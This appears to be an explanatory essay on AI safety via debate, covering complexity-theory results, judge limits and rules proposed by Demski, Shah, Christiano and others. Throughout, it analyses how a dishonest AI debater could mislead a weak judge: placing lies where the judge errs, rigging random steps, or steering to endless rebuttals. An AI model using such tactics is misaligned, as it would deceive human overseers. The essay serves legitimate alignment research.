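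*PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some very long calculations need little memory because the computer can keep reusing it. For example, a computer that counts the primes below 2^100 by testing each number would run about 10^30 tests, but it only has to remember the number it is testing and the count so far. PSPACE includes all of P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

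Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Such a judge can decide problems in P alone, and problems in NP when given one debater's case with no reply. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play always gives the right answer in a polynomial number of statements. They call this an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. If the analogy holds, the judge's weakness limits what debate can settle much less than one might expect.

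### A formula as a debate

The proof takes only a few lines, because complexity theorists already knew how to turn any problem in PSPACE into questions about *quantified formulas*. A quantified formula is a statement about variables that can be true or false, in which "there is" or "for all" introduces each variable. Here is a small one:

There is an *x* such that for all *y* there is a *z* such that (*x* or *y*) and (*y* differs from *z*).

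Here 1 means true and 0 means false. The formula becomes a debate when Alice argues that it is true and Bob argues that it is false. Alice chooses values for the "there is" variables, *x* and *z*, and Bob chooses a value for the "for all" variable, *y*. They choose in the order the variables appear. The judge then puts in the three values, and Alice wins if both brackets are true. Whichever debater is right about the formula can win whatever the other chooses.

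This formula is true. Alice chooses *x* = 1, which makes the first bracket true for either value of *y*. After Bob chooses *y*, she chooses the opposite value for *z*, which makes the second bracket true. She has to play well, because if she opened with *x* = 0, Bob would choose *y* = 0 and win.

Suppose the debate stops before Alice's last move and the rules set *z* to 0. The second bracket is then true only if *y* is 1, so Bob sets *y* to 0 and wins. The verdict is "false", although the formula is true and both debaters played perfectly. If the rules set *z* to 1 instead, Bob would still win by setting *y* to 1.

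The shortened debate correctly answers a different question, which is whether some *x* makes (*x* or *y*) and (*y* differs from 0) true for all *y*. No *x* does. Optimal play in a truncated debate always determines who wins the truncated game, but this may not answer the question you started with.

Alice gains from moving last because she can see *y* before she chooses *z*. Her advantage here is part of the question, since the formula puts *z* after *y*. If the formula instead required an *x* and a *z* that work for all *y*, she would have to choose *z* before seeing *y*, and the formula would be false. The question of where to go on vacation specifies no order of moves, so the advantage of moving last has no bearing on the right answer.

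### Finding the lie in a sum

A longer debate can lead the judge to one small part of a question that is too large to check as a whole. Suppose a judge can add no more than two numbers, and the question is what 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 6 and 4 add up to. The answer is 38, but Alice says 40. The rules require her to state the sum of each half of the list. Bob then says which half is wrong, and they do the same with that half.

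| Numbers in dispute | Alice's claim | The judge's check | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 6, 4 | The halves come to 17 and 23, which makes 40. | 17 + 23 is 40. | The second half is wrong. |
| 9, 2, 6, 4 | The halves come to 11 and 12, which makes 23. | 11 + 12 is 23. | The second half is wrong. |
| 6, 4 | 6 + 4 = 12 | 6 + 4 is 10, so Alice loses. | |

Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but she couldn't have removed it. If she had given the true sums of the first two halves, 17 and 21, the judge would have noticed that they don't add up to 40. Whenever the total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong, so Bob always has a false claim to pursue. If Alice had said 38, the true total, Bob could have challenged any half, and she could have kept giving true sums until they reached a pair that the judge could confirm.

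The proof leaves the last claim unanswered but makes it checkable. Nobody replies to "6 + 4 = 12", and the judge can find the error without a reply by doing the addition. Premise 1 is also false at this point, because nothing Alice could add would convince a judge who has done the sum.

The rules also limit the length of the chain. Each challenge halves the list, so two challenges reduce eight numbers to a pair, and 19 challenges do the same for a list of 1,048,576 numbers. For the longer list, the judge checks 20 additions instead of doing all 1,048,575. In the passport dispute, by contrast, the debaters moved from postage to passport agencies to appointments, and each new claim was no easier for the judge to check than the one before.

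Suppose the debate about the sum stops one step earlier, when Bob has challenged the second half and Alice hasn't yet divided it. The judge must then decide whether 9, 2, 6 and 4 add up to 23. The dispute has shrunk from eight numbers to four, but this judge can't add four numbers either. Knowing that 17 + 23 = 40 doesn't help, because that is true whatever the four numbers add up to. The judge would be just as stuck if Alice had honestly said 38 and Bob had wrongly challenged her claim that the same four numbers add up to 21. If the judge believes Alice whenever this happens, she wins with the false total, and if the judge believes Bob, she loses with the correct one.

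A real polynomial-time judge could add up any list it had time to read. Irving and colleagues use the same method on a question too large for such a judge to work through alone, the number of primes in a huge range. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half, and Bob says which half she is lying about. For the primes below 2^100, the judge only has to add and subtract until a hundred halvings leave a single number, which it then tests for primality.

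They also apply the method to a long computer simulation, such as one of a physical system. Alice gives the state at the end and halfway through, Bob picks a half to dispute, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. This works if each state determines the next one. If chance plays a part in each step, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the final result is very improbable. The judge checks one step, finds nothing wrong, and accepts a misleading answer. As with the handwritten digits, the judge can check the last claim, but it doesn't settle the question. Irving and colleagues note that the question could specify all the random numbers in advance, but they doubt that realistic debaters could learn to play that version.

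### One level for each change of speaker

The number of statements a debate needs depends on the question. One is enough for the judge to find out whether Alice has a case that would convince them, and two are enough to find out whether she has a case that survives every reply Bob could make. The vacation question has this second form if the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, because it asks whether there is a destination that no other beats.

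A third statement adds another "there is", a fourth adds another "for all", and so on. Complexity theorists call the resulting series of classes the *polynomial hierarchy*, and each extra statement takes the debate up one level. The formula above has the three-statement form, but anyone could settle it by trying all eight combinations of values. The levels matter when each statement can be long, because there are then far too many combinations to try.

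A debate moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy only when the speaker changes, as when Bob responds to Alice or she responds to him. Letting Alice make two statements in a row doesn't add a level, because she could have combined them into one.

If two neighbouring levels turned out to contain the same problems, then all the levels above them would contain those problems and no others. The hierarchy would *collapse*, as complexity theorists put it. Most of them believe that it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this. If they are right, no fixed number of statements is enough for all of PSPACE. Some problems defeat every debate of ten statements and others defeat every debate of a thousand, in the sense that any polynomial-time judge will sometimes give the wrong verdict even after optimal play. (This has to be a claim about whole problems. On any single question, either a judge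 who always says yes or a judge who always says no will be right.)

Complexity theory's strongest support for the argument from endless rebuttal is that any single limit on debate length is probably too short for some questions. But the theorem also guarantees that, for any PSPACE problem, some limit that grows polynomially with the length of the question is long enough for every question, so rebuttal on each one is bounded.

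Irving and colleagues suggest letting debaters say when a debate is too short. Suppose the question is who wins a game under perfect play, and the debaters have 100 moves to settle it. Alice can answer that the game will last too long to tell. She then plays to delay the end while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her; otherwise, she has shown that she was right. The debaters can therefore settle whether 100 moves are enough, even if they can't settle who wins the game. This works only if the judge rewards such answers, but Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if it becomes too easy to win by pleading ignorance.

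### Halving a computation

The 2018 theorem assumes that even the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Bob may have to count an astronomical number of primes to find out which half of the range Alice is lying about. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives protocols in which the honest debater can beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, yet needs to do only slightly more work than solving the problem without a debate would take. The protocols are "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both do limited work.

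In the simplest protocol, Alice and Bob debate the output of a computer program that runs for *T* steps. Alice says the output is "yes" and Bob says it is "no".

1. Alice gives the program's *middle state*, which is everything the program would have in memory after half of its steps, together with its place in the instructions.
2. Bob says which half of the run she has got wrong, the part before the middle state or the part after it.
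3. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and continue until only one step is in dispute.
4. The judge checks that each state Alice gave is a possible state of the program, and that the program really would go from the first of the last two states to the second in one step.

The program could compute the earlier sum by adding the eight numbers one at a time. Its running total should go 3, 11, 16, 17, 26, 28, 34, 38, but Alice says it ends at 40. She gives 17 as the total after four steps and 28 after six, and each time Bob says the error comes later. She then gives 34 after seven steps, so the last step must go from 34 to 40. The judge sees that the last number is 4, and that 34 + 4 is 38. If Alice had given 36 after seven steps, Bob would have chosen the seventh step, in which the program supposedly gets from 28 to 36 by adding 6.

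The debaters don't have to follow a running total from beginning to end, because Alice states the total at the halfway point before anyone has agreed that it is right. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a program of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds and one of about a million steps takes 20.

The proof has two cases. If Alice is honest, she runs the program once, keeps a record, and reports the true middle state of whichever half Bob chooses, so every check succeeds. If she is lying about the output, at least one half of the run must be wrong whatever middle state she gives, and Bob can find out which by running the program himself. The honest debater's work is roughly *T* times the logarithm of *T*.

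Some of the program's steps can be questions for a person, such as whether a scientific study has an obvious flaw. The debaters predict how people would answer these questions, and the judge asks an actual person only if the last disputed step is one of them. A debate about a computation with thousands of human judgements therefore needs a person to make at most one. The paper gives the example of training an AI system to draft contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but nobody can afford to have an expert read every draft in full.

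Bob is essential to this. Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted system, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE. But as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains, their methods need an exact mathematical definition of the task, and the result does not hold in general once the computation includes a "black box" such as human judgement, which can be asked questions but not inspected.

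The paper also has a faster protocol, in which Alice writes out the whole run at once. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and whatever it depends on. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little the judge needs to read. In one of its protocols, Alice gives the output of every logic gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs. With about a million gates, that is 20 binary digits for the number and three for the values.

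Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for every debate with a polynomial number of statements and a polynomial-time judge, so that the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In their conclusion, they give a figure of around 20 digits for a question a million digits long, however complex the problem. That seems a little optimistic, because their formula gives 43 digits for a circuit with a trillion gates, though this is still tiny. Bob speaks last in this protocol, but this gives him no unfair advantage, because he loses the debate if he points at a gate that works correctly.

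### When people disagree about the last step

The halving protocol assumes that human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, but people often disagree. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* handles this by having Alice state a probability at each step. In the paper's example, Alice reviews published studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, following a plan that excludes any study with a clear flaw. She leaves one out and says that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob thinks this estimate is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

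If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts Alice's final answer. As with the unrevealed pixel, Bob's silence is good evidence for that answer, because he could have objected after any step and won if Alice's probability was too far from the correct value.

Tiny errors in thousands of probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the theorem applies only to computations that are not too sensitive to them. If every probability shifts by some small amount, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by at most *K* times as much. The theorem also guarantees only that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, though the judge can improve this by holding many debates and taking the majority verdict.

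The number of human ratings depends only on *K*, not on the length of the computation. With the constants in the proof and *K* equal to 1, the raters would have to answer the disputed question about 20 million times. The proof was meant to show that the number stays constant, and a more careful analysis could presumably reduce it a great deal.

### What the judge and the question have to be like

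All of these proofs assume that the judge does the final check reliably. If the judge in the first sum debate had believed that 6 + 4 = 12, Alice would have won with her lie, and Bob could have done nothing about it.

A judge who is nearly always right may still not be good enough, because Alice chooses where to put the lie. A list of 1,048,576 numbers contains 524,288 neighbouring pairs. If the judge consistently gets one pair in a thousand wrong, Alice has about 524 pairs to choose from and needs only one. She can pick a false total that matches the judge's mistake and arrange her sums so that the error falls on that pair. So a judge who is 99.9% accurate on single additions might be wrong in almost every debate if Alice can predict their mistakes. Asking several people helps with random slips but not with a mistake that most of them share.

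The protocol with human raters allows for disagreement but not for this kind of shared mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong about some questions, and its slides list biased judges as a subject for future research. The proofs also leave out the chance that a person makes a mistake in a check because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, an algorithm does the checking and asks people for only a few judgements.

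The debate must also have enough rounds. In the halving protocol, the number needed is easy to work out from how long the program runs. Stopping one round early leaves two steps to check instead of one, which may not matter much to a real judge. But stopping ten rounds early leaves 1,024 steps, which the judge may be no more able to check than the whole program.

Finally, the question has to break down into parts that the judge can check. Sums and programs do so by definition. Irving and colleagues also consider a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice can't now attack the theorem, or anything else before the lemma, because she has said that the *first* mistake is in the lemma. The debaters can therefore narrow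 the dispute to a single inference. The judge might be able to check that inference without understanding all the words in it, just as you can see that if all wugs are daxes and this is a wug, then it is a dax. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in an inference that looks logical but hides a flaw.

Most questions don't come already divided into steps that can be checked separately. To choose between Alaska and Bali, the judge has to weigh the weather against the cost and the trouble with the passport. Alice could state how much each consideration counts and let Bob challenge any of them, but Irving and colleagues are confident in this approach only when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as addition. The doubly-efficient protocols also require that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument step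 by step. Even when a question can be broken down this way, Bob has to know which part is false, and Li and colleagues point out that this may be much harder than producing the parts was for Alice. If a question has no smallest parts, Alice may be able to defend a false claim by moving to another one each time Bob challenges her, without reaching anything the judge can check.

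## What happens if a false claim can always be defended a little longer?

Demski, who worked at the research institute MIRI, wrote *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* in December 2020 to see whether debate could work without assuming that questions break down into checkable parts (MIRI 2021). Factored cognition means answering a question by splitting it into smaller ones. Without checkable parts, a debater may be able to defend a false claim forever, so Demski needed another reason to expect that claim to lose.

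Demski started from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if some future would violate your values, someone could explain to you why it is bad. He applied the same idea to arguments by assuming that every bad argument has a defeater, including bad arguments that are themselves offered as defeaters. He didn't claim that Armstrong's hypothesis is clearly true, but he found it hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way nobody could explain.

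Bad explanations can also convince people. Demski imagined a judge who is choosing a delivery route and approves any route that the AI system calls "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distances. The judge would correct the mistake if someone pointed it out. But a judge like this might also believe a false objection to a good route, at least until someone answered it.

### Fighting on for the last word

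Suppose Alice has given the true answer and Bob has no honest rebuttal left. In a zero-sum debate, Bob is certain to lose if he concedes. If he can always find a convincing false rebuttal, and Alice can always find a convincing reply, then whoever speaks last wins. Bob should therefore lie and hope the debate ends before Alice can reply.

Ending the debate at random stops the debaters from knowing who will speak last, but it doesn't make the verdict more informative. If each statement has a 10% chance of being the last and both debaters keep going, the debater about to speak has about a 53% chance of getting the last word. Bob would be sure to win under a fixed limit of six statements, but with a random ending he wins about half the time, whether or not he is right. Demski's point was that this is still an improvement for a debater who would otherwise be certain to lose.

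Shah was less worried by this. If Alice speaks first and tells the truth, the trainers can use her answer whatever Bob does. He also pointed out that Bob can keep defending a false claim without winning the debate. Demski accepted that honesty could be an equilibrium, but called it an extremely weak one. If every claim has a convincing rebuttal, Bob does no worse by lying than by conceding, and he does better by lying if Alice sometimes fails to find the rebuttal.

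### The price of a lie

Demski's scoring rule, which gives a debater one point for a convincing rebuttal and deducts two for being rebutted, was meant to make conceding attractive. The judge assesses each statement when it is made, assuming that nobody will rebut it.

In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that bans pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains a point and the first loses two. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that people at the office are too health-conscious for donuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second system concedes. The person gets a kitten, and each system finishes with a score of minus one.

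More generally, let *L* be the penalty and *p* the chance that the debate ends before the opponent can reply. If the opponent always exposes a lie when the debate continues, a convincing false rebuttal earns on average

1 − *L*(1 − *p*).

Conceding earns nothing, so lying pays whenever this is above zero.

| Chance that the debate ends first | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
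| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a penalty of one, the average is *p*, so a debater gains on average by lying if there is any chance of having the last word. With a penalty of two, the debater gains on average only if the debate is more likely to end than to continue. Demski also wanted the scores to accumulate, so that a debater who has already lied has no special reason to lie again. In an ordinary debate with a single verdict at the end, a debater who lied early may have to keep lying to have any hope of winning.

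The rule needs an ending that the debaters can't predict, such as a random one. If everyone knows which turn is last, *p* is 1 on that turn and a lie earns a full point whatever the penalty. Suppose every statement has a convincing rebuttal, a concession ends the debate, and the limit is six statements. Bob will rebut on turn six, because nobody can answer him. On turn five Alice would gain one point and then lose two, so she would concede. That makes it safe for Bob to rebut on turn four, so Alice would concede on turn three, and Bob can safely rebut her opening claim on turn two. With a limit of five, the same reasoning leads Bob to concede on turn two. The opening claim therefore falls with a limit of six and stands with a limit of five, as it did when the debaters argued to the end, so the penalty only shortens the debate.

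### Penalising the truth

The formula assumes that the opponent always answers a lie and never has a convincing answer to the truth. Shah's objection, that an honest debater might concede to a lie for fear of a dishonest reply, applies to the second part of this assumption. Demski replied, "You're right, that's really bad."

The formula can also include the opponent's chance of success. If the opponent finds a convincing reply with probability *q* when the debate continues, a rebuttal earns 1 − *L*(1 − *p*)*q* on average, counting only the next reply. Suppose debaters find a convincing reply to 90% of false rebuttals and 60% of true ones, and each statement has a 10% chance of being the last.

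- With a penalty of one, a false rebuttal earns 0.19 and a true one 0.46, so debaters will make both.
- With a penalty of one and a half, a false rebuttal loses about 0.2 and a true one earns about 0.2, so debaters will make only true ones.
- With a penalty of two, a false rebuttal loses 0.62 and a true one loses 0.08, so debaters will make neither, and any false opening claim stands.

In this example, a penalty between about 1.24 and 1.85 works. To find that range, the trainers would have to know the two success rates, which presumably vary from question to question. If debaters could answer true and false rebuttals equally often, no penalty would work, because both kinds of rebuttal would earn the same whatever the penalty.

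Demski's own figure was two. He concluded that the chance of a convincing dishonest reply has to be below 50% in every case, which he called "a pretty high bar". His essay also compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by causing the other a larger loss. A debater who doesn't trust its opponent has good reason to resign as early as it can.

### When rebuttals run out, and when they don't

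Shah claimed that in an ordinary zero-sum debate, honesty is the only equilibrium when every chain of rebuttals ends within the debate's length. Demski's penalty isn't needed in that case.

If only some chains never end, Shah's view that honesty is usually the better strategy may be too hopeful, because the debaters choose which chain to follow. Suppose a false claim about Alaska has 99 lines of defence that collapse quickly and one that never does. A liar who knows this will always use that one. Demski noted that a dishonest player only needs to steer the conversation towards subjects on which it can keep arguing.

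When no chain ends, the tie Shah described appears under Demski's own rule. Suppose each statement has a 10% chance of being the last, and both debaters concede to true statements and rebut false ones. Bob can gain a point by attacking a true statement, but Alice will rebut him if the debate continues, so he loses 0.8 points on average. If he attacks a false statement, Alice concedes and he keeps his point. Neither debater can do better by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs.

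Suppose instead that both debaters concede to *false* statements and rebut true ones. When Bob answers a falsehood with the truth, Alice rebuts him if the debate continues, and he loses 0.8 on average. When he attacks the truth with a falsehood, Alice concedes, and he keeps his point. The scores are the same as before, so this is an equilibrium too. A penalty of a hundred wouldn't help, because it would punish honesty in the second equilibrium as heavily as lying in the first.

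Shah suspected that in practice the debaters would end up in one of two patterns, neither of which depends on what is true. Either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or they would rebut each other until the debate stopped and the last speaker won.

### Are lies harder to find?

Demski added a note to his essay conceding that if a dishonest debater can argue forever, there are "bigger problems" than his scoring rule could solve.

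Demski and Shah still differed over what to assume instead. Shah thought that some true claims must have no convincing false rebuttal. Demski was reluctant to rely on this. For any given claim, some possible string of text may well persuade a person to reject it, and he saw no strong reason to think people are immune. He preferred to assume only that false rebuttals are harder to find during training than true ones.

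On this view, honest debaters could stay honest even though a better strategy exists. Training changes an AI system in small steps, so its first lies would be clumsy, and an honest opponent would expose them. To benefit, the system would have to learn "the whole art of lying" in a single step. Shah agreed that one could make this kind of argument for debate.

The assumption is more plausible than the one it replaced, but the safety it offers may be temporary. It concerns what debaters can find, so it could be true of one generation of systems and false of the next. Demski supposed that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a rebuttal to anything, and he said that spelling the argument out had made him somewhat less confident in debate. The assumption also makes his scoring rule less necessary. If lies are hard to find, a liar will soon run out of them, and would lose an ordinary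 zero-sum debate too.

Training might also give honest debaters too little practice at answering dishonest objections, which Demski saw as a problem. Once both debaters are honest, they concede as soon as they can, so they rarely reach the later stages of a debate, where the system would learn to defeat such objections.

Demski's scoring rule may have one advantage. Suppose researchers had a tool that could look inside an AI system and detect when it was trying to deceive, and they penalised any debater it caught. Under his rule the penalty would do no harm, because both debaters can be honest and one can concede. In a zero-sum debate where Alice has already given the best answer, Bob may have nothing to say except lies, so the same penalty might stop him from arguing at all. The tool would also break the tie between the two equilibria, because it wouldn't rely on the judge's opinion.

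### Two and two make five

A debater can also keep defending a false claim by adding support for it, without rebutting anything. Shah argued that an honest first speaker always wins a debate of unlimited length if the true answer has a finite supporting argument that ends in checkable claims. Bob has to keep disputing smaller parts of Alice's argument, as in the debate about the sum of eight numbers, until the debate reaches a claim the judge can check.

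Demski replied that Bob doesn't need to dispute any part of Alice's argument. In his example, Alice says that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Bob says that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and 3 is one more than 2. When Alice asks which of her claims is wrong, Bob says he doesn't know, but something must be, since his own argument shows the answer is 5. He can support 2 + 3 = 6 by saying that 2 + 4 = 7, and support that by saying that 2 + 5 = 8. Each sum would follow from the next, but all of them are wrong. The example is meant to stand for long calculations in which the judge can follow each step but, unlike here, can't check any of the totals.

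The support for a claim can also be circular. Bob could say that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. The sum debate avoided both problems because each new claim was about a shorter list than the one before, so the debaters eventually had to reach a pair of numbers. A debate about whether Alaska would be more fun has no list to shorten, so it could run into either problem.

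Shah preferred rules that make each debater attack the other's argument. If a liar could still choose which argument to pursue, he suggested pursuing both arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work. Alice's argument would then reach something the judge could check, however long Bob's went on.

A debate that ends at random may stop before the judge can check anything. In the debate about 1,048,576 numbers, Alice makes 20 claims and Bob makes 19 challenges before the judge can check a pair. If each statement has a 10% chance of being the last, the debate reaches that point less than 2% of the time. To reach it even half the time, the chance of ending would have to be below about 2% per statement. Demski also noted that when nobody knows how long the debate will last, Bob can say that his argument is very long and hope the debate ends before anyone finds the contradiction.

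### Paying to continue

Commenters on another proposal, *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), came up with a possible solution. The proposal was to train one AI system to predict what a person will end up believing, and a second to find arguments that would prove the prediction wrong. In the version they discussed, an argument could cite the first system's predictions as evidence, so the commenters worried that wrong predictions might support each other in a circle. One asked whether debate had the same problem.

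Another replied that in a debate the opponent can at least point out a circle, if the debate is long enough to go all the way round it. For longer circles, a third suggestion was to make debaters give up some of their score to *recurse*, which means continuing the debate on one disputed claim. Both debaters state their answers, and the judge doesn't trust a disputed claim by default. Either debater can then recurse on a claim of its choice, and wins if this leads to a claim that the judge can check and decides in its favour.

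Suppose a debater loses one point for each continuation, the debate allows 20 continuations, and reaching a favourable checkable claim earns 30 points. If Alice has a true answer with a supporting argument 15 steps long, she loses 15 points and earns 30. If Bob has a false answer with endless support, he can lose 20 points and gain nothing. He does better by not continuing at all, but then the judge has no reason to believe him. Alice can state her own answer and let Bob spend points on his, without following his argument to its end or showing that it has no end.

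The reward for success has to exceed the total penalties for the longest argument the debate allows. If success earned only ten points, Alice would lose five points overall by proving that she was right, so she would rationally keep quiet. With a large enough reward, any penalty, however small, makes defending a false claim endlessly unprofitable, provided that the liar really can't reach a checkable claim that seems to favour it.

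The commenter who defended this rule said that an answer supported only by an infinite argument would lose to one supported by a finite argument, and draw with one that had no support. Circular support would do no better. This rule improves on letting the last speaker win, because Bob can no longer gain by adding another step.

### What if nobody pays?

The rule gives much less guidance when neither debater can reach a checkable claim. One commenter asked how the judge should decide if the debaters disagree and nobody pays. The reply was that the judge should ignore claims with only circular support, and that an honest debater with a good argument would pay to give it. But this doesn't settle debates where the honest debater's argument is too long.

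Suppose the limit is 20 steps and the shortest argument for the true answer has 21. Alice would lose 20 points defending her answer and still fail, just as Bob would, so neither tries. The judge sees two unsupported answers, one true and one false. A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* who had worked on debate rules acknowledged that debaters have no incentive to be honest if they know something but have no argument for it that people can understand and that ends in time.

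The commenter suggested getting round the limit by having each debater commit to an entire argument in advance. Its opponent would then point to the weakest claim in it, or to a part that never reaches anything checkable, so the debaters wouldn't have to work through the argument one step at a time. But a debater with limited computing power may not be able to find the weak point in an enormous argument.

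In the passport dispute, a draw may be the normal result. If the judge has only the transcript, neither Alice nor Bob can reach a claim the judge can check, so neither has any reason to pay. The judge learns nothing beyond their opening answers, which were Alaska from Alice and Bali from Bob. A draw is better than being misled by whoever spoke last, but the rules of debate still require a winner. If the judge tosses a coin, a true answer wins no more often than a false one, so training on the result doesn't reward honesty.

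Allowing the answer "nobody can tell" would help with some of these draws. Demski asked what a debate should conclude about Plato's lunch on a particular day if he ate fish but no evidence of it survives. Shah said the honest answer is that the question can't be settled, or perhaps a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. If Bob insists that Plato ate fish, Alice can challenge him to support the claim, and he will fail. With payment, she wouldn't have to argue, because Bob's unwillingness to pay would count against him. But he would be just as unwilling if he had a sound argument that was one step too long.

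## How should a judge treat a claim nobody had time to answer?

The judge needs a way to treat claims that nobody challenged, whether or not debaters are penalized for continuing. Demski raised this problem in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), a question he posted online five months before the essay with his scoring rule. He wanted an instruction for the judge that would meet three conditions. When both debaters play as well as possible, the truth should win. While the debaters are still bad at arguing, the judge's verdicts should push them in the right direction, or training may stall. And a person with some coaching should be able to follow the instruction both early and late in training.

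### If nobody rebutted it, it stands

Judges of high-school debates often use the simple rule for rebuttal chains, which reversed the verdict in the passport dispute with every new statement. In training, the rule has the advantage that a debater who exposes a mistake always gets credit for it, even if the judge's opinion on the main question doesn't change. Demski nevertheless called it "a terrible rule", because it rewards a debater for getting the last word, and he didn't examine it further. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) still proposes borrowing from the formats of competitive debating.

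### Vote for whoever seems right

The judge could instead ignore conventions and choose the answer that seems more likely to be true. The judge would then give the last claim only as much weight as it seems to deserve. Demski wanted this rule to work but thought it would teach the debaters very little.

When both debaters are still unreliable, catching Alice in a lie hardly shows that Bob's own answer is right, so an honest judge may vote for Alice anyway and Bob gets nothing for catching her. In the debate about a sum, the judge also has no reason to believe the totals a debater states for the two halves, so a debater gains little by stating them. Even after the debaters have become reliable, a judge who still distrusts them sees many unconfirmed totals and a few sums of two numbers, which aren't enough to work out the full sum.

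A trusting judge causes a different problem. If Alice answers first and can pick the best answer, Bob has to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will assume that Bob is probably lying and discount even his correct rebuttals, which gives Alice less reason to be careful. Demski feared that training would stop rewarding honesty just as it began to produce honest debaters.

In a reply to Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy defended the honest vote. She suggested that debaters could first learn from records of human debates, so that they wouldn't depend entirely on wins and losses. She also preferred yes-or-no questions with sides assigned in advance, which would leave the judge with no reason to favour whoever spoke first. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his worries, though he had heard the criticism that many questions turn out to have answers like "it depends". Assigning sides also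 means that one debater has to defend a falsehood, so the outcome depends on whether the other has enough time to expose it.

### The first falsehood loses

According to Irving and colleagues, Alice should lose if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the debate. Demski took from this the idea of a stricter rule, under which the first debater to say something the judge thinks is false loses. The opponent may help the judge see that it is false. If neither debater says anything false, the judge votes honestly. Demski liked this rule at first because he thought debaters would learn to stay honest for longer and longer.

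But a debater can avoid being caught by saying as little as possible. Demski showed this with a comic dialogue about a long sum. One debater, here called Alice, says the sum is 92 and gives no support. The other, Bob, says it is 91, because the halves come to 50 and 41. Alice says he is lying but won't say where. The judge can't add up either half, so can't recognise anything either debater has said as false. The judge votes for Alice because first speakers are usually right. Bob's two totals only added two more statements that might turn out to be wrong.

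The halving method requires the judge to trust Bob's totals if Alice could have disputed one and didn't. Under the first-falsehood rule, the judge considers only what they can evaluate for themselves, so they don't penalize Alice for failing to pick a half.

### Counting the time left

Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the original debate paper, proposed a rule that does give weight to silence, in an answer to Demski's post. How much weight it gets depends on how much longer the debate could have gone on:

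- With no steps left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
- With *N* + 1 steps left and no challenge, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every one of their statements in a debate of *N* steps.
- If a debater does challenge a statement, the two of them spend the remaining time on that statement.

The challenge uses one step, so *N* + 1 becomes *N*. The rule works by induction. What a challenge can achieve with three steps left depends on how the judge would decide with two left, which depends on how they would decide with one left, which depends on their best guess with none left.

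The table shows the passport dispute with a limit of four statements. For each statement, it gives the conclusion the judge may draw if the debate stops there, either because the other side doesn't challenge the statement or because time has run out.

| Last statement | Steps left | What the judge may assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice: The passport won't arrive in time. | 3 | She could have defended it through an objection from Bob, a reply from her and another statement from him. |
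| 2. Bob: Expedited service takes only two weeks. | 2 | He could have defended it through an objection from Alice and one reply. |
| 3. Alice: With postage it could take seven. | 1 | It would have survived one objection from Bob, with no reply from her. |
| 4. Bob: A passport agency can see urgent travellers in person. | 0 | Nothing, because Alice had no turn in which to object. |

If the debaters use all four statements, Bob wins under the high-school rule. Under Christiano's rule, the judge has to decide how believable the remark about passport agencies is and ignore Alice's silence. A judge who has heard of such agencies may choose Bali, and one who suspects that Bob made them up may choose Alaska. Bob therefore does best to end on a claim the judge will believe without further argument.

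Now suppose Alice lets Bob's second statement pass. She could have mentioned the postage, and Bob would have had one reply. She presumably didn't expect to win that exchange, so the judge has some reason to believe Bob. But she would have had the same reason to keep quiet if she had needed five more statements to expose a flaw in his claim.

An extra step can help the judge a great deal or not at all, depending on the question. In the debate about eight numbers, Bob needs two challenges to expose a false total. If he has time for both and makes neither, the judge can be confident of Alice's total, but if he has time for only one, his silence is very weak evidence that the total is right.

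### What follows from surviving *N* steps?

Christiano acknowledged that his assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss good objections. Even at the end of training, he said, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to win by a significant margin in a debate of *N* steps.

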